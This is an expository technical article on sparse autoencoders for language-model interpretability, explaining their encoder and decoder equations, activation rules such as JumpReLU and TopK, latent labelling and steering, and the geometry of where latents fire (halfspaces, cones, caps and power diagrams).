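# Where sparse autoencoder features fire and what their decoder vectors do: halfspaces, cones and steering

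## How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, use SAEs to find recognisable concepts inside language models and to change what the models write. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs in language processing.

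An SAE has thousands or millions of units, called latents or SAE features. Each latent has an encoder, which determines when the latent switches on, and a decoder vector, which the latent adds to the reconstructed activation while it is on. The encoder and decoder vector are separate sets of numbers, although most discussions treat them as a single "feature".

### Activations, neurons and directions

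A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector of numbers, the activation x, for each token position. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides SAEs for open models including Qwen3-8B, where x has 4,096 coordinates. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, though some work on the output of a single component inside a layer.

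Reading a network's internal state one neuron (one coordinate) at a time works badly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and no useful description covers all four.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the idea that a model with n coordinates stores far more than n concepts, each as a fixed direction in the n-dimensional space. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere, but the interference stays small as long as each input contains only a few concepts. A neuron then responds slightly to every direction that has a component along its axis.

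Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. It also describes a causal version from earlier work, which makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The measurement claim is that a linear probe, which scores an activation by its dot product with a fixed vector, can detect the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept.

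The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for current language models, but finds abundant evidence that some human-readable concepts lie close to a direction over a useful range. How well a linear probe detects a concept can depend on how the concept is described. Lee and Canby's survey describes a model of the board game Othello in which linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. SAEs don't need the strong form to be true. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the model did part of its computation non-linearly.

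### The equations

For each latent i, the SAE first takes the dot product of the activation with that latent's encoder vector w_i and adds a bias b_i. The result is the latent's pre-activation:

u_i = w_i·x + b_i

A nonlinear rule σ then turns most of the pre-activations into zeros. What remains is the latent's firing strength, f_i(x). A latent fires on x if f_i(x) is greater than zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the firing strengths:

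x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_M(x) d_M

Here M is the number of latents, d_i is the decoder vector of latent i, and b_dec is a constant vector that the SAE adds for every input. Since nearly all the firing strengths are zero, the sum has only a few nonzero terms. M is much larger than the number of coordinates in x. For example, the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 latents, sixteen for every coordinate. Some SAEs subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which only shifts each b_i by a constant. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trains its SAEs with this subtraction and folds it into the encoder bias afterwards.

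Training runs over a large collection of activations and adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise a loss of the form

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, is a penalty that grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly, and λ sets its weight. Neither term refers to meaning, and neither refers to what the language model does with the activation in later layers. (McDougall and colleagues fine-tune a few of their SAEs on the model's predictions as well, but this is an extra step.)

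Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the firing strengths. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, comes up again in the discussion of interventions.

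The L1 penalty has two known defects. The first is that an SAE can lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every firing strength and doubling every decoder vector, so designers usually fix the decoder vectors at length one or build their length into the penalty. The second is shrinkage, in which the penalty makes firing strengths too small. If a single latent should reconstruct the value 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2, half the true value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave shrinkage as their reason for separating the decision of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire. Newer SAEs separate the two with a different nonlinear rule, and either penalise the L0 count (the number of latents that fire, regardless of strength) or fix it.

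### Four rules for which latents fire

The table applies three of the common rules to four latents with pre-activations 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −2.

| Rule | Firing strength of latent i | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | u_i if u_i > 0, otherwise 0 | 3, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU, every θ_i = 2 | u_i if u_i > θ_i, otherwise 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | u_i if u_i is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 |

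JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged once it passes the latent's own learned threshold θ_i, so the firing strength jumps from zero to just above θ_i. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends only on its own pre-activation, so a flat boundary separates the activations where it fires from those where it does not. Under TopK, it also depends on the other latents' pre-activations, so a latent can stop firing because others have become larger, even if its own pre-activation has not changed. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, note that TopK also sets any negative value to zero, but with thousands of latents the k largest are normally all positive.

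TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number vary by pooling all the pre-activations from a batch of n activations and keeping the n × k largest. For example, a batch might contain the activation from the table and a second one with pre-activations 5, 4, 2 and −1. If k is 2, the four largest values in the pool are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first activation gets one latent and the second gets three. In the paper's trained SAEs, the number of latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

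Because BatchTopK's selection depends on the rest of the batch, the same activation could get different descriptions in different batches. SAEs trained with BatchTopK therefore use a fixed threshold at inference. Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest positive firing strength in each of several batches, average these minima to get a single threshold θ, and then run the SAE as a JumpReLU SAE with that θ for every latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method. People who steer or label with a BatchTopK SAE are thus normally using thresholds rather than a ranking.

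Some current SAEs select active latents by threshold and others by ranking. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) consists mainly of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE has between 16,000 and 1 million latents. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK SAEs, with k set to 50 or 100, for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates SAEs from both suites.

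### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label the latents. To name one, researchers run the SAE over a large body of text, record f_i(x) at every token, and collect the passages where it is highest. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they displayed from the top 20 passages for each latent. The passages for their best-known latent were about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. With tens of thousands of latents, researchers don't read the passages by hand. In the procedure *Qwen-Scope* describes, a stronger language model reads them and writes a short summary of what they share.

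Researchers can also start with a concept and search for a matching latent. They collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't, then look for the latent whose average firing strength differs most between the two sets. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, match latents to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by measuring the share of a post's tokens on which each latent fires. All of these methods match latents to concepts by how the latents fire, which is the encoder's output. Jørgensen and Hansen also discard latents that score low on a separate estimate of how well they steer.

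The strongest examples are also a biased sample of the places where a latent fires. At lower strengths, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on other bridges and monuments, and on nearby tourist attractions. To check for this bias, Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade how well about a thousand firings of each of four latents matched the latent's label. The strong firings matched well. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples. They ask that the label predict firing on unseen texts, including near misses on which the latent should not fire.

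### How an intervention uses a latent

The simplest intervention is additive steering. While the model runs, one adds a fixed multiple α of the decoder vector to the activation, and the later layers continue from the result:

x′ = x + α d_i

A negative α pushes away from the concept. The edit is the same whether or not the latent was firing.

Clamping instead sets the latent to a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen, who follow Templeton and colleagues here, spell out the steps: encode x, compute the error e = x − x̂, replace f_i(x) with c, decode, and add e back. Everything except the change to latent i cancels, which leaves

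x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

Without adding e back, the edit would also delete whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the measured effect would mix the two changes. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, expresses c as a multiple of the latent's highest recorded firing strength, since a value that is large for one latent may be ordinary for another.

Ablation is clamping with c = 0, and it subtracts the latent's current contribution:

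x′ = x − f_i(x) d_i

Suppose a latent fires at strength 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Steering with α = 10 adds 10 d_i to both activations. Clamping the latent to 10 adds 7 d_i to the first and 10 d_i to the second. Ablation subtracts 3 d_i from the first and doesn't change the second. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also uses a milder variant, mean-ablation, which sets the latent to its average over the task's texts instead of to zero.

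*Qwen-Scope* gives an example of labelling a latent and then intervening on it. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt in a mixture of English and Chinese. The Qwen team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on that answer, found one associated with Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it during generation. The model then answered entirely in English.

### Two vectors under one label

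In that example, the team found the latent by its firing and then intervened with its decoder vector. This worked, but the equations don't guarantee that it will. The firing strength f_i(x) depends on the encoder vectors, biases and thresholds, not on d_i. If someone replaced d_i with an arbitrary vector after training, the latent would fire on the same texts and keep its label, but steering with it would have a different effect. Similarly, changing w_i could give the latent a new label without altering the edit α d_i. In clamping and ablation, the encoder affects only how far the activation moves along d_i.

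In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair, in which the encoder reads from the residual stream and the decoder writes into it. They object to the common practice of identifying a feature with its decoder vector alone. They also argue that a description of the texts where a latent fires cannot specify how activating or suppressing it changes the model's computation.

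Training connects the encoder and decoder vectors, because d_i has to help reconstruct the activations on which latent i fires. McDougall and colleagues initialize each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, then let the two diverge during training. The label comes from the encoder, the intervention uses the decoder, and only the reconstruction loss connects them. How much a label can predict about steering depends on how strong that connection is, and assessing it starts with describing exactly where a latent fires.

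## The set of activations on which a latent fires

The firing region of latent i is the set of activations x for which f_i(x) is greater than zero. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls it the latent's receptive field, the term neuroscientists use for the inputs that make a neuron respond. Neither the region nor the firing strength depends on the decoder. The region is a halfspace under ReLU and JumpReLU. Under TopK, it can consist of several separate pieces and may exclude the latent's own encoder direction.

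### ReLU and JumpReLU: one side of a flat boundary

A ReLU latent fires when w_i·x + b_i > 0. The activations where w_i·x + b_i = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line in a plane. This hyperplane is perpendicular to w_i, and the latent fires on every activation on the side that w_i points towards. A JumpReLU latent fires when w_i·x + b_i > θ_i, which shifts the boundary to a parallel hyperplane. The ReLU condition is the case θ_i = 0.

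The boundary point nearest to the origin lies along w_i, so it has the form h_i w_i/‖w_i‖, where ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i and h_i is an unknown number. Putting this point into w_i·x + b_i = θ_i gives h_i‖w_i‖ + b_i = θ_i, and therefore

h_i = (θ_i − b_i) / ‖w_i‖

The boundary's distance from the origin is |h_i|. If h_i is positive, the origin lies outside the firing region, and the latent fires only when an activation's component along w_i exceeds h_i. If h_i is negative, the latent fires at the origin too.

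For example, if a latent has encoder vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and a bias of −5, its boundary with a ReLU lies at distance 1 from the origin. The activation (1, 1) has pre-activation 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the latent fires on it. A threshold of 5 moves the boundary out to distance 2, so the latent no longer fires on (1, 1).

The latent's firing strength depends only on the component of x along w_i. In a model whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, an activation can move any distance in the 2,303 perpendicular directions without changing that strength. Moving it any distance further along w_i makes the latent fire more strongly. A halfspace therefore has no centre and no second boundary further along w_i, unlike the bounded regions that some other methods use.

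### What the threshold adds

Lowering the bias by θ_i would give the same halfspace as a threshold of θ_i. The difference is in the firing strengths. With a lower bias, the strength rises gradually from zero at the boundary, and every strength is smaller by θ_i. With a threshold, the strength jumps from zero to θ_i at the boundary and equals the full pre-activation beyond it. Hindupur and colleagues write this as

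JumpReLU(u) = ReLU(u − θ) + θ H(u − θ)

where H is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The term ReLU(u − θ) is what a latent with a lowered bias would give, and θ H(u − θ) adds back the missing θ. In the example above, the activation (2, 2) has pre-activation 9. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 5 fires on it at strength 9, while a ReLU latent with its bias lowered to −10 fires at strength 4.

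*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why the jump helps. Its example is a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. With a ReLU, the latent also fires on some activations that lack the concept. Lowering the bias removes these false positives but makes the latent underestimate the concept's strength when it is present. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the high values.

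The Gated SAE, an earlier design with the same geometry, uses one formula to determine whether a latent fires and another to compute how strongly. The formulas share an encoder direction but have their own scales and biases, so they define two parallel hyperplanes. The latent starts to fire at one, and its strength is measured from the other. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a JumpReLU latent, with θ_i as the gap between the hyperplanes in units of pre-activation.

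Training sets θ_i by a trade-off at the boundary. Raising θ_i slightly switches the latent off on the activations just beyond the boundary. Each of these then adds λ less to the sparsity penalty, but its reconstruction usually gets worse. According to the gradient that *Jumping Ahead* derives, the two effects balance when

E[2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂) | u_i = θ_i] = λ

The left side is the increase in squared error from switching latent i off, averaged over activations on the boundary. Because the decoder vector d_i appears in this condition, it influences where the boundary settles during training, even though replacing d_i afterwards would not move the boundary.

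In SAEs trained with BatchTopK, such as those in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, each latent also fires on a halfspace, because these SAEs use a fixed threshold at inference. All latents share that threshold, but their boundaries lie at different distances from the origin because b_i and ‖w_i‖ vary between latents.

### From one latent to a whole pattern

An SAE with M latents has M hyperplanes, which cut activation space into many smaller regions, and the same set of latents fires throughout each one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the region where one latent fires, whatever the others do, from the region where every latent has a specified state, on or off. Labels and steering usually concern one latent, so the first, larger kind of region is the relevant one.

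Two JumpReLU latents in a plane show the difference between a firing region and a pattern region. Suppose their encoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their biases are zero and both thresholds are 1. The lines x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1 divide the plane into four pattern regions, where neither latent fires, only latent 1 fires, only latent 2 fires, or both fire. Latent 1's firing region is the halfspace x_1 > 1, which is the union of the "only latent 1" and "both" regions. In general, a latent's firing region is the union of all the pattern regions in which it fires.

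A pattern region is the set of activations that satisfy M inequalities, one for each latent. The region is therefore an intersection of halfspaces, which is a convex polyhedron. A polyhedron is a region with finitely many flat faces, and it may extend to infinity. It is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) proves that pattern regions are convex polyhedra by writing the inequalities as Hx > c, where each row of the matrix H corresponds to one inequality. If two activations satisfy every inequality, so does any weighted average of them.

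M latents have 2^M conceivable firing patterns, but many of these may not occur for any activation. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight firing patterns of three latents cannot occur when activations are two-dimensional.

Within one pattern region, the SAE is a simple function. If S is the set of latents that fire, the reconstruction is

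x̂ = b_dec + Σ_{i in S} (w_i·x + b_i) d_i

Within a region where the same set of latents fires, the SAE's reconstruction is an affine function of the activation x, meaning a linear function plus a constant. This function changes from one region to the next, so the SAE as a whole is a piecewise affine map. If 50 latents fire in a region, all reconstructions there lie in a flat subset of at most 50 dimensions, even if the activations have thousands of coordinates.

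The reconstruction can jump at the border between two regions, depending on the activation function. With ReLU, the affine functions agree at the border because a latent switches on at strength zero. With JumpReLU, the reconstruction jumps by θ_i d_i when latent i switches on. With TopK, when latent j replaces latent i at a shared pre-activation u, the reconstruction jumps by u(d_j − d_i).

Budd and colleagues use this description to compare SAEs with older methods. K-means clustering divides data into regions and represents every point in a region by the average of that region's points. An SAE can also represent variation within a region. A piecewise affine method that fits a separate set of directions to each region would be more accurate, but its coordinates in one region would be unrelated to those in another. An SAE gives up that accuracy and uses the same d_i wherever latent i fires,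 which makes it possible to give the latent one label. In a small test with 100 points from three clusters in a plane, a TopK SAE had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with a separate direction for each cluster.

### TopK: a union of convex pieces

Under TopK, latent i fires when its pre-activation is positive and at most k − 1 other latents have larger ones. The comparisons with other latents determine the shape of the region. Latent i ranks above latent j when

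(w_i − w_j)·x + b_i − b_j > 0

This is again a halfspace, but its boundary is perpendicular to the difference between the two encoder vectors, and not to w_i itself.

Latent i can fire only if at most k − 1 other latents outrank it. For each possible set of outranking latents, the activations on which exactly those latents outrank latent i satisfy one inequality per other latent, plus the condition that u_i is positive. These activations form a convex region with flat faces. The firing region is the union of these convex regions over all such sets, as Zhang and colleagues show, so it need not be convex.

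The pattern regions are convex under TopK too. For a given set of k latents to fire, each of them must rank above each of the M − k others, which takes k(M − k) inequalities. For an SAE with 64,000 latents and k = 50, this comes to about 3.2 million.

If the encoder of a TopK SAE has no biases, each piece is a cone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) train SAEs of this type on models including GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their encoder subtracts a learned centring vector c from the activation x and computes u_i = w_i·(x − c). Multiplying x − c by a positive number t multiplies every pre-activation u_i by t. Their signs and ranking stay the same, so the same latents fire. A piece that contains x therefore contains every point c + t(x − c) with t > 0, and the cone's apex is c. Hindupur and colleagues call these pieces hyperpyramids because they have flat sides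 and a single corner.

Other TopK SAEs have encoder biases. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, computes w_i·x + b_i and applies a ReLU before selecting the k largest values. With biases, the flat boundaries generally do not meet at a common point, so the pieces are polyhedra but not cones. Far from the origin, the biases matter little compared with w_i·x, and the pieces look increasingly like cones.

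### An example with two wedges

A TopK SAE with three latents in a plane shows how different these regions can be from halfspaces. Let k = 2, let the biases and the centring vector be zero, and let the encoder vectors be w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (2, 1) and w_3 = (2, −1). The table gives the pre-activations at four points.

| Activation | u_1 | u_2 | u_3 | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
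| (1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

Latent 1 fires at (1, 2) and at (1, −2), but not at their midpoint (1, 0), although its pre-activation is 1 at all three. To find the whole region, compare the pre-activations at a general point. Latent 2 outranks latent 1 when x_1 + x_2 > 0, and latent 3 outranks it when x_1 − x_2 > 0. Latent 1 drops out when both conditions hold, which happens when x_1 > |x_2|. Leaving ties aside, it therefore fires when

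0 < x_1 < |x_2|

This region consists of two separate wedges, one between 45 and 90 degrees above the horizontal axis and the other its mirror image below. The gap between them is 90 degrees wide, and latent 1's encoder vector (1, 0) points along its middle, so the latent never fires on an activation that points exactly in its own encoder direction. The latent can also stop firing as its pre-activation rises. Between (1, 2) and (3, 2), its pre-activation rises from 1 to 3, but it stops firing because latent 3's pre-activation rises faster.

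The region also depends on k. With k = 3, TopK keeps every latent, so latent 1 fires on the whole half-plane x_1 > 0. With k = 1, it never fires. Gao and colleagues varied k in trained SAEs and found that as k increased, the reconstruction error fell until k was slightly above its training value, then rose substantially. They also replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, which turns every firing region into a halfspace. The reconstructions were as good as with TopK when fewer latents fired on average than in training, and worse when more did. Training on several values of k at once removed this discrepancy.

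The example assumes a ReLU as well as the ranking, so a latent with a negative pre-activation cannot fire. Without the ReLU, latent 1 would be among the top two, with a negative value, on the entire left half-plane, which would join the two wedges. At (−1, 0), for instance, the pre-activations are −1, −2 and −2. Gao and colleagues include the ReLU in their code, although it makes no visible difference to training in SAEs with thousands of latents.

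Zhang and colleagues give an equivalent example on a line, with pre-activations 1, x + 2 and −x + 2, which are the values along the vertical line x_1 = 1 in the plane above. They use the term rank interference for cases where a latent has a positive pre-activation but doesn't fire because too many other latents have larger ones. Rank interference also occurs in SAEs of real language models. In one TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent that responds roughly to the letter "s" near the start of a token failed to fire on 682 tokens that begin with "s". They report that when such latents in TopK SAEs failed to fire in this way, their pre-activations were usually positive, but other latents had larger pre-activations.

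### TopK regions as a power diagram

Budd and colleagues prove that the pattern regions of a TopK SAE always form what geometers call a K-th-order power diagram, where K is the k of TopK. The term builds on a simpler one. A Voronoi diagram starts from a set of points, called sites, and divides space into cells so that each cell contains everything closer to its own site than to any other. A power diagram gives each site μ_i a weight α_i and compares

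‖x − μ_i‖² − α_i

instead of plain distances, so a site with a larger weight gets a larger cell. In a K-th-order power diagram, each cell belongs to a set of K sites. A point is in the cell if each of those K sites has a smaller weighted distance to it than every other site has.

The proof consists of choosing the right sites and weights. Let the site of latent i be its encoder vector w_i, and let its weight be α_i = 2b_i + ‖w_i‖². Expanding the square then gives

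‖x − w_i‖² − α_i = ‖x‖² − 2w_i·x − 2b_i = ‖x‖² − 2u_i

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the K latents with the smallest weighted distances are the K with the largest pre-activations. Conversely, for any K-th-order power diagram there is a TopK encoder whose pattern regions are the diagram's cells. The theorem concerns which latents rank in the top K, whether or not their pre-activations are positive.

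There are more than 10^175 ways to choose 50 latents from 64,000, and each choice is a possible cell. But the cells' positions are not independent, because the same 64,000 encoder vectors and biases determine all of them.

A TopK latent may not fire close to its encoder vector, even though the formula contains a distance. In the two-wedge example, the weights are 1, 5 and 5. The activation (1, 0) is latent 1's site, so its weighted distance to that site is 0 − 1 = −1. Its weighted distance to each of the other two sites is smaller, at 2 − 5 = −3. Latents 2 and 3 rank higher than latent 1 because their encoder vectors are longer.

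If all the encoder vectors had the same length and there were no biases, the weights would be equal and the diagram would be a K-th-order Voronoi diagram. Each latent would then fire at its own encoder vector, and its region would be in one piece. This is because if an activation is closer to w_i than to w_j, so is every point on the straight line from that activation to w_i. Latents that rank below latent i at the start of the line therefore stay below it. Gao and colleagues initialize each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, but training can change the lengths afterwards, so a latent's region could still be in separate pieces.

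### Activations of equal length: caps

The description of a halfspace becomes simpler if all activations have the same length. Gao and colleagues, for example, scale every activation to length one before encoding it. Suppose the common length is r, and let φ be the angle between x and the encoder vector w_i. Then w_i·x = r‖w_i‖ cos φ, and the condition for firing, w_i·x + b_i > θ_i, becomes

cos φ > (θ_i − b_i) / (r‖w_i‖) = h_i / r

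Among activations of length r, the latent fires on those within a certain angle of the encoder direction w_i. These activations form a cap on the sphere of radius r, centred on w_i like the area around a pole on a globe. If h_i is zero, the cap covers half the sphere. As h_i grows, the cap shrinks, and once h_i reaches r, the latent never fires on activations of that length. If h_i is negative, the cap covers more than half the sphere.

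The width of the cap depends on the activation's length. If h_i is 10, an activation of length 20 has to lie within 60 degrees of w_i for the latent to fire, while one of length 100 can be up to about 84 degrees away. Determining whether the latent fires therefore requires the activation's length as well as its cosine similarity with the encoder vector.

### How wide a cap is in 2,304 dimensions

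A cap extending 84 degrees from a fixed vector covers nearly half of all directions in two or three dimensions, but very few in the activation space of a language model. Budd and colleagues run some of their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. The cosine between a random direction in n dimensions and a fixed vector is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 1/48, or about 0.021, for n = 2,304. The distribution is very close to a bell curve, and the top 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average. So about 0.1% of random directions have a cosine above 3.09/48 = 0.064 with the fixed vector, which puts them within about 86 degrees of it.

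| Share of random directions inside the cap | Cosine at the edge | Angle at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.027 | 88.5° |
| 1% | 0.048 | 87.2° |
| 0.1% | 0.064 | 86.3° |
| 1 in a million | 0.099 | 84.3° |

A cap that extends 60 degrees from its centre contains fewer than one in 10^140 random directions. Practically all random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given encoder vector.

A share of 0.1% is of the same order as the firing rates of real latents. In a TopK SAE with M latents, k of which fire on each token, the average latent fires on a fraction k/M of tokens, which is about 0.08% for M = 64,000 and k = 50. If activations pointed in random directions, the boundary of a latent with this firing rate would be only about 6 or 7% of the activations' length from the origin.

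### Why real activations differ from random directions

Real activations are spread unevenly over directions, partly because they can share a large common component. To generate artificial points that resemble image and text embeddings, Zhang and colleagues measure the average direction of the real embeddings, then draw each point's length and its angle to that direction from the ranges found in the real data. Points in random directions would have been almost perpendicular to the average.

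A common component can change a firing rate completely. Suppose every activation has a cosine of 0.9 with the average direction and is otherwise random, and an encoder vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the average direction. The cosine between the encoder vector and an activation is then about 0.09, give or take 0.01. A cap with its edge at 0.064, which would contain 0.1% of random directions, would contain more than 99% of these activations. In terms of the equations, if m is the average activation and x = m + y, then

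w_i·x + b_i = w_i·y + (b_i + w_i·m)

so the average acts as an addition to the bias. This is why it is more informative to measure angles and distances from the average of the data, or from the SAE's centring vector, than from the origin. Activations may also vary much more along some directions than along others, so that two boundaries at the same distance from the average can cut off very different shares of the data.

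SAEs are useful because a latent can detect a concept even in activations at a wide angle to its encoder vector w_i. If the model represents concepts as directions, an activation that contains a concept has an extra component along that concept's direction. Suppose an activation is the sum of 50 perpendicular vectors of equal length, and w_i points along one of them. The angle between the activation and w_i is 82 degrees, but its cosine, 1/√50 or about 0.14, is almost seven standard deviations above what a random direction would give. A boundary can therefore separate the activations that contain the concept from nearly all of those that don't, even though both groups are at wide angles to w_i. Real activations without the concept differ from random ones because they can contain other concepts whose directions partly overlap with w_i. This overlap can produce the low but positive pre-activations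 that a JumpReLU threshold screens out.

Regions of the same kind can contain very different amounts of data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs had. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of the total, or about 80 per SAE, and tended to be harder to interpret. The hyperplane of such a JumpReLU latent passes through the bulk of the data instead of cutting off a small part at the edge.

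A halfspace extends without limit on one side of its boundary, so it also contains activations that no text produces. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the part of a firing region that contains data from the whole region. Researchers choose labels by looking at texts, so a label is based only on the part with data. An intervention can move an activation into the rest of the halfspace, where there are no example texts to check the label against.

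## Which concepts a halfspace or cone can pick out

To compare a latent with a concept, Zhang and colleagues treat the concept as a set of activations. For example, "starts with s" is the set of activations that a model produces at tokens starting with "s". A latent exactly matches a concept if it fires on every activation in the concept's set and on no others in the data.

Most matches between latents and concepts are imperfect, and the F1 score is the usual measure of their quality. Precision P is the share of a latent's firings that fall on the concept, recall R is the share of the concept on which the latent fires, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A latent that fires on the whole concept and on an equal number of other activations has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

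### When one halfspace is enough

Let C be the concept's activations and D all the other activations in the data. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. In a plane, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A closed hull includes its edge. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU latent can separate C from D if and only if the convex hull of C and the closed convex hull of D have no points in common.

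One direction of the proof constructs the latent. If the hulls don't meet, there is a shortest line segment between them. The latent's boundary is the hyperplane that bisects this segment at a right angle. No point of either hull can lie beyond the boundary, because the line from that point to its own hull's end of the segment would contain a point closer to the other hull than that end is.

The other direction holds because the pre-activation of a weighted average is the weighted average of the pre-activations. If a latent's pre-activation is positive everywhere on C and zero or negative everywhere on D, it is also positive on the hull of C and zero or negative on the hull of D. The two hulls therefore share no point.

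Suppose a model stored temperature along a line, with cold texts between 0 and 8, mild texts between 10 and 20, and hot texts between 22 and 30. A single latent can pick out the hot texts by firing above 21, but none can pick out the mild texts, because the convex hull of the cold and hot texts runs from 0 to 30 and contains all the mild ones.

### When several latents have to fire together

Two latents can isolate the mild texts if one fires above 9 and the other below 21, since only mild texts activate both. In general, a finite group of ReLU latents can separate C from D by all firing together if and only if the convex hull of C avoids the closure of D (D plus its limit points). This condition is weaker than the one for a single latent because the hull of C has to avoid only the other points, not their hull.

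To construct the group, we can place a boundary between any point of D and the hull of C. That boundary also excludes the point's near neighbours. Since the theorem assumes bounded data, finitely many such boundaries exclude all of D. Conversely, the region where every latent in a group fires is convex, so a group that fires on all of C also fires on the whole hull of C, including any point of D inside it.

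Enough latents together can therefore isolate a concept that other concepts surround. But they can't isolate a ring-shaped concept from what lies in its middle, however many there are, because the ring's convex hull contains the middle. This limit doesn't apply to a TopK latent, because its firing region need not be convex, as in the two-wedge example.

Both theorems concern what suitable encoder vectors could do, not what training finds. The number of latents needed can also be large. For a concept that fills a smooth convex body in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that m well-chosen latents can reduce the error to at most a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions, but 256 times as many in 17 dimensions.

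### Clusters, images and reviews

Zhang and colleagues first tested trained SAEs on eight clusters of 10,000 points in a plane. They ranked the latents by individual F1 for a cluster, then measured the F1 of the region where the top N all fire. They reported the best of ten training runs because their theorems are about what is possible. Results varied considerably between runs.

For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. In a TopK SAE, one latent reached 0.441 and three reached 0.958. A cluster on the outside was easier, and in some ReLU SAEs a single latent matched it perfectly. But in another ReLU SAE, the best single latent for the same outer cluster reached only 0.475, and three reached 0.996. Needing several latents therefore doesn't prove that a concept is hard to separate, since the SAE may lack the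 right boundary.

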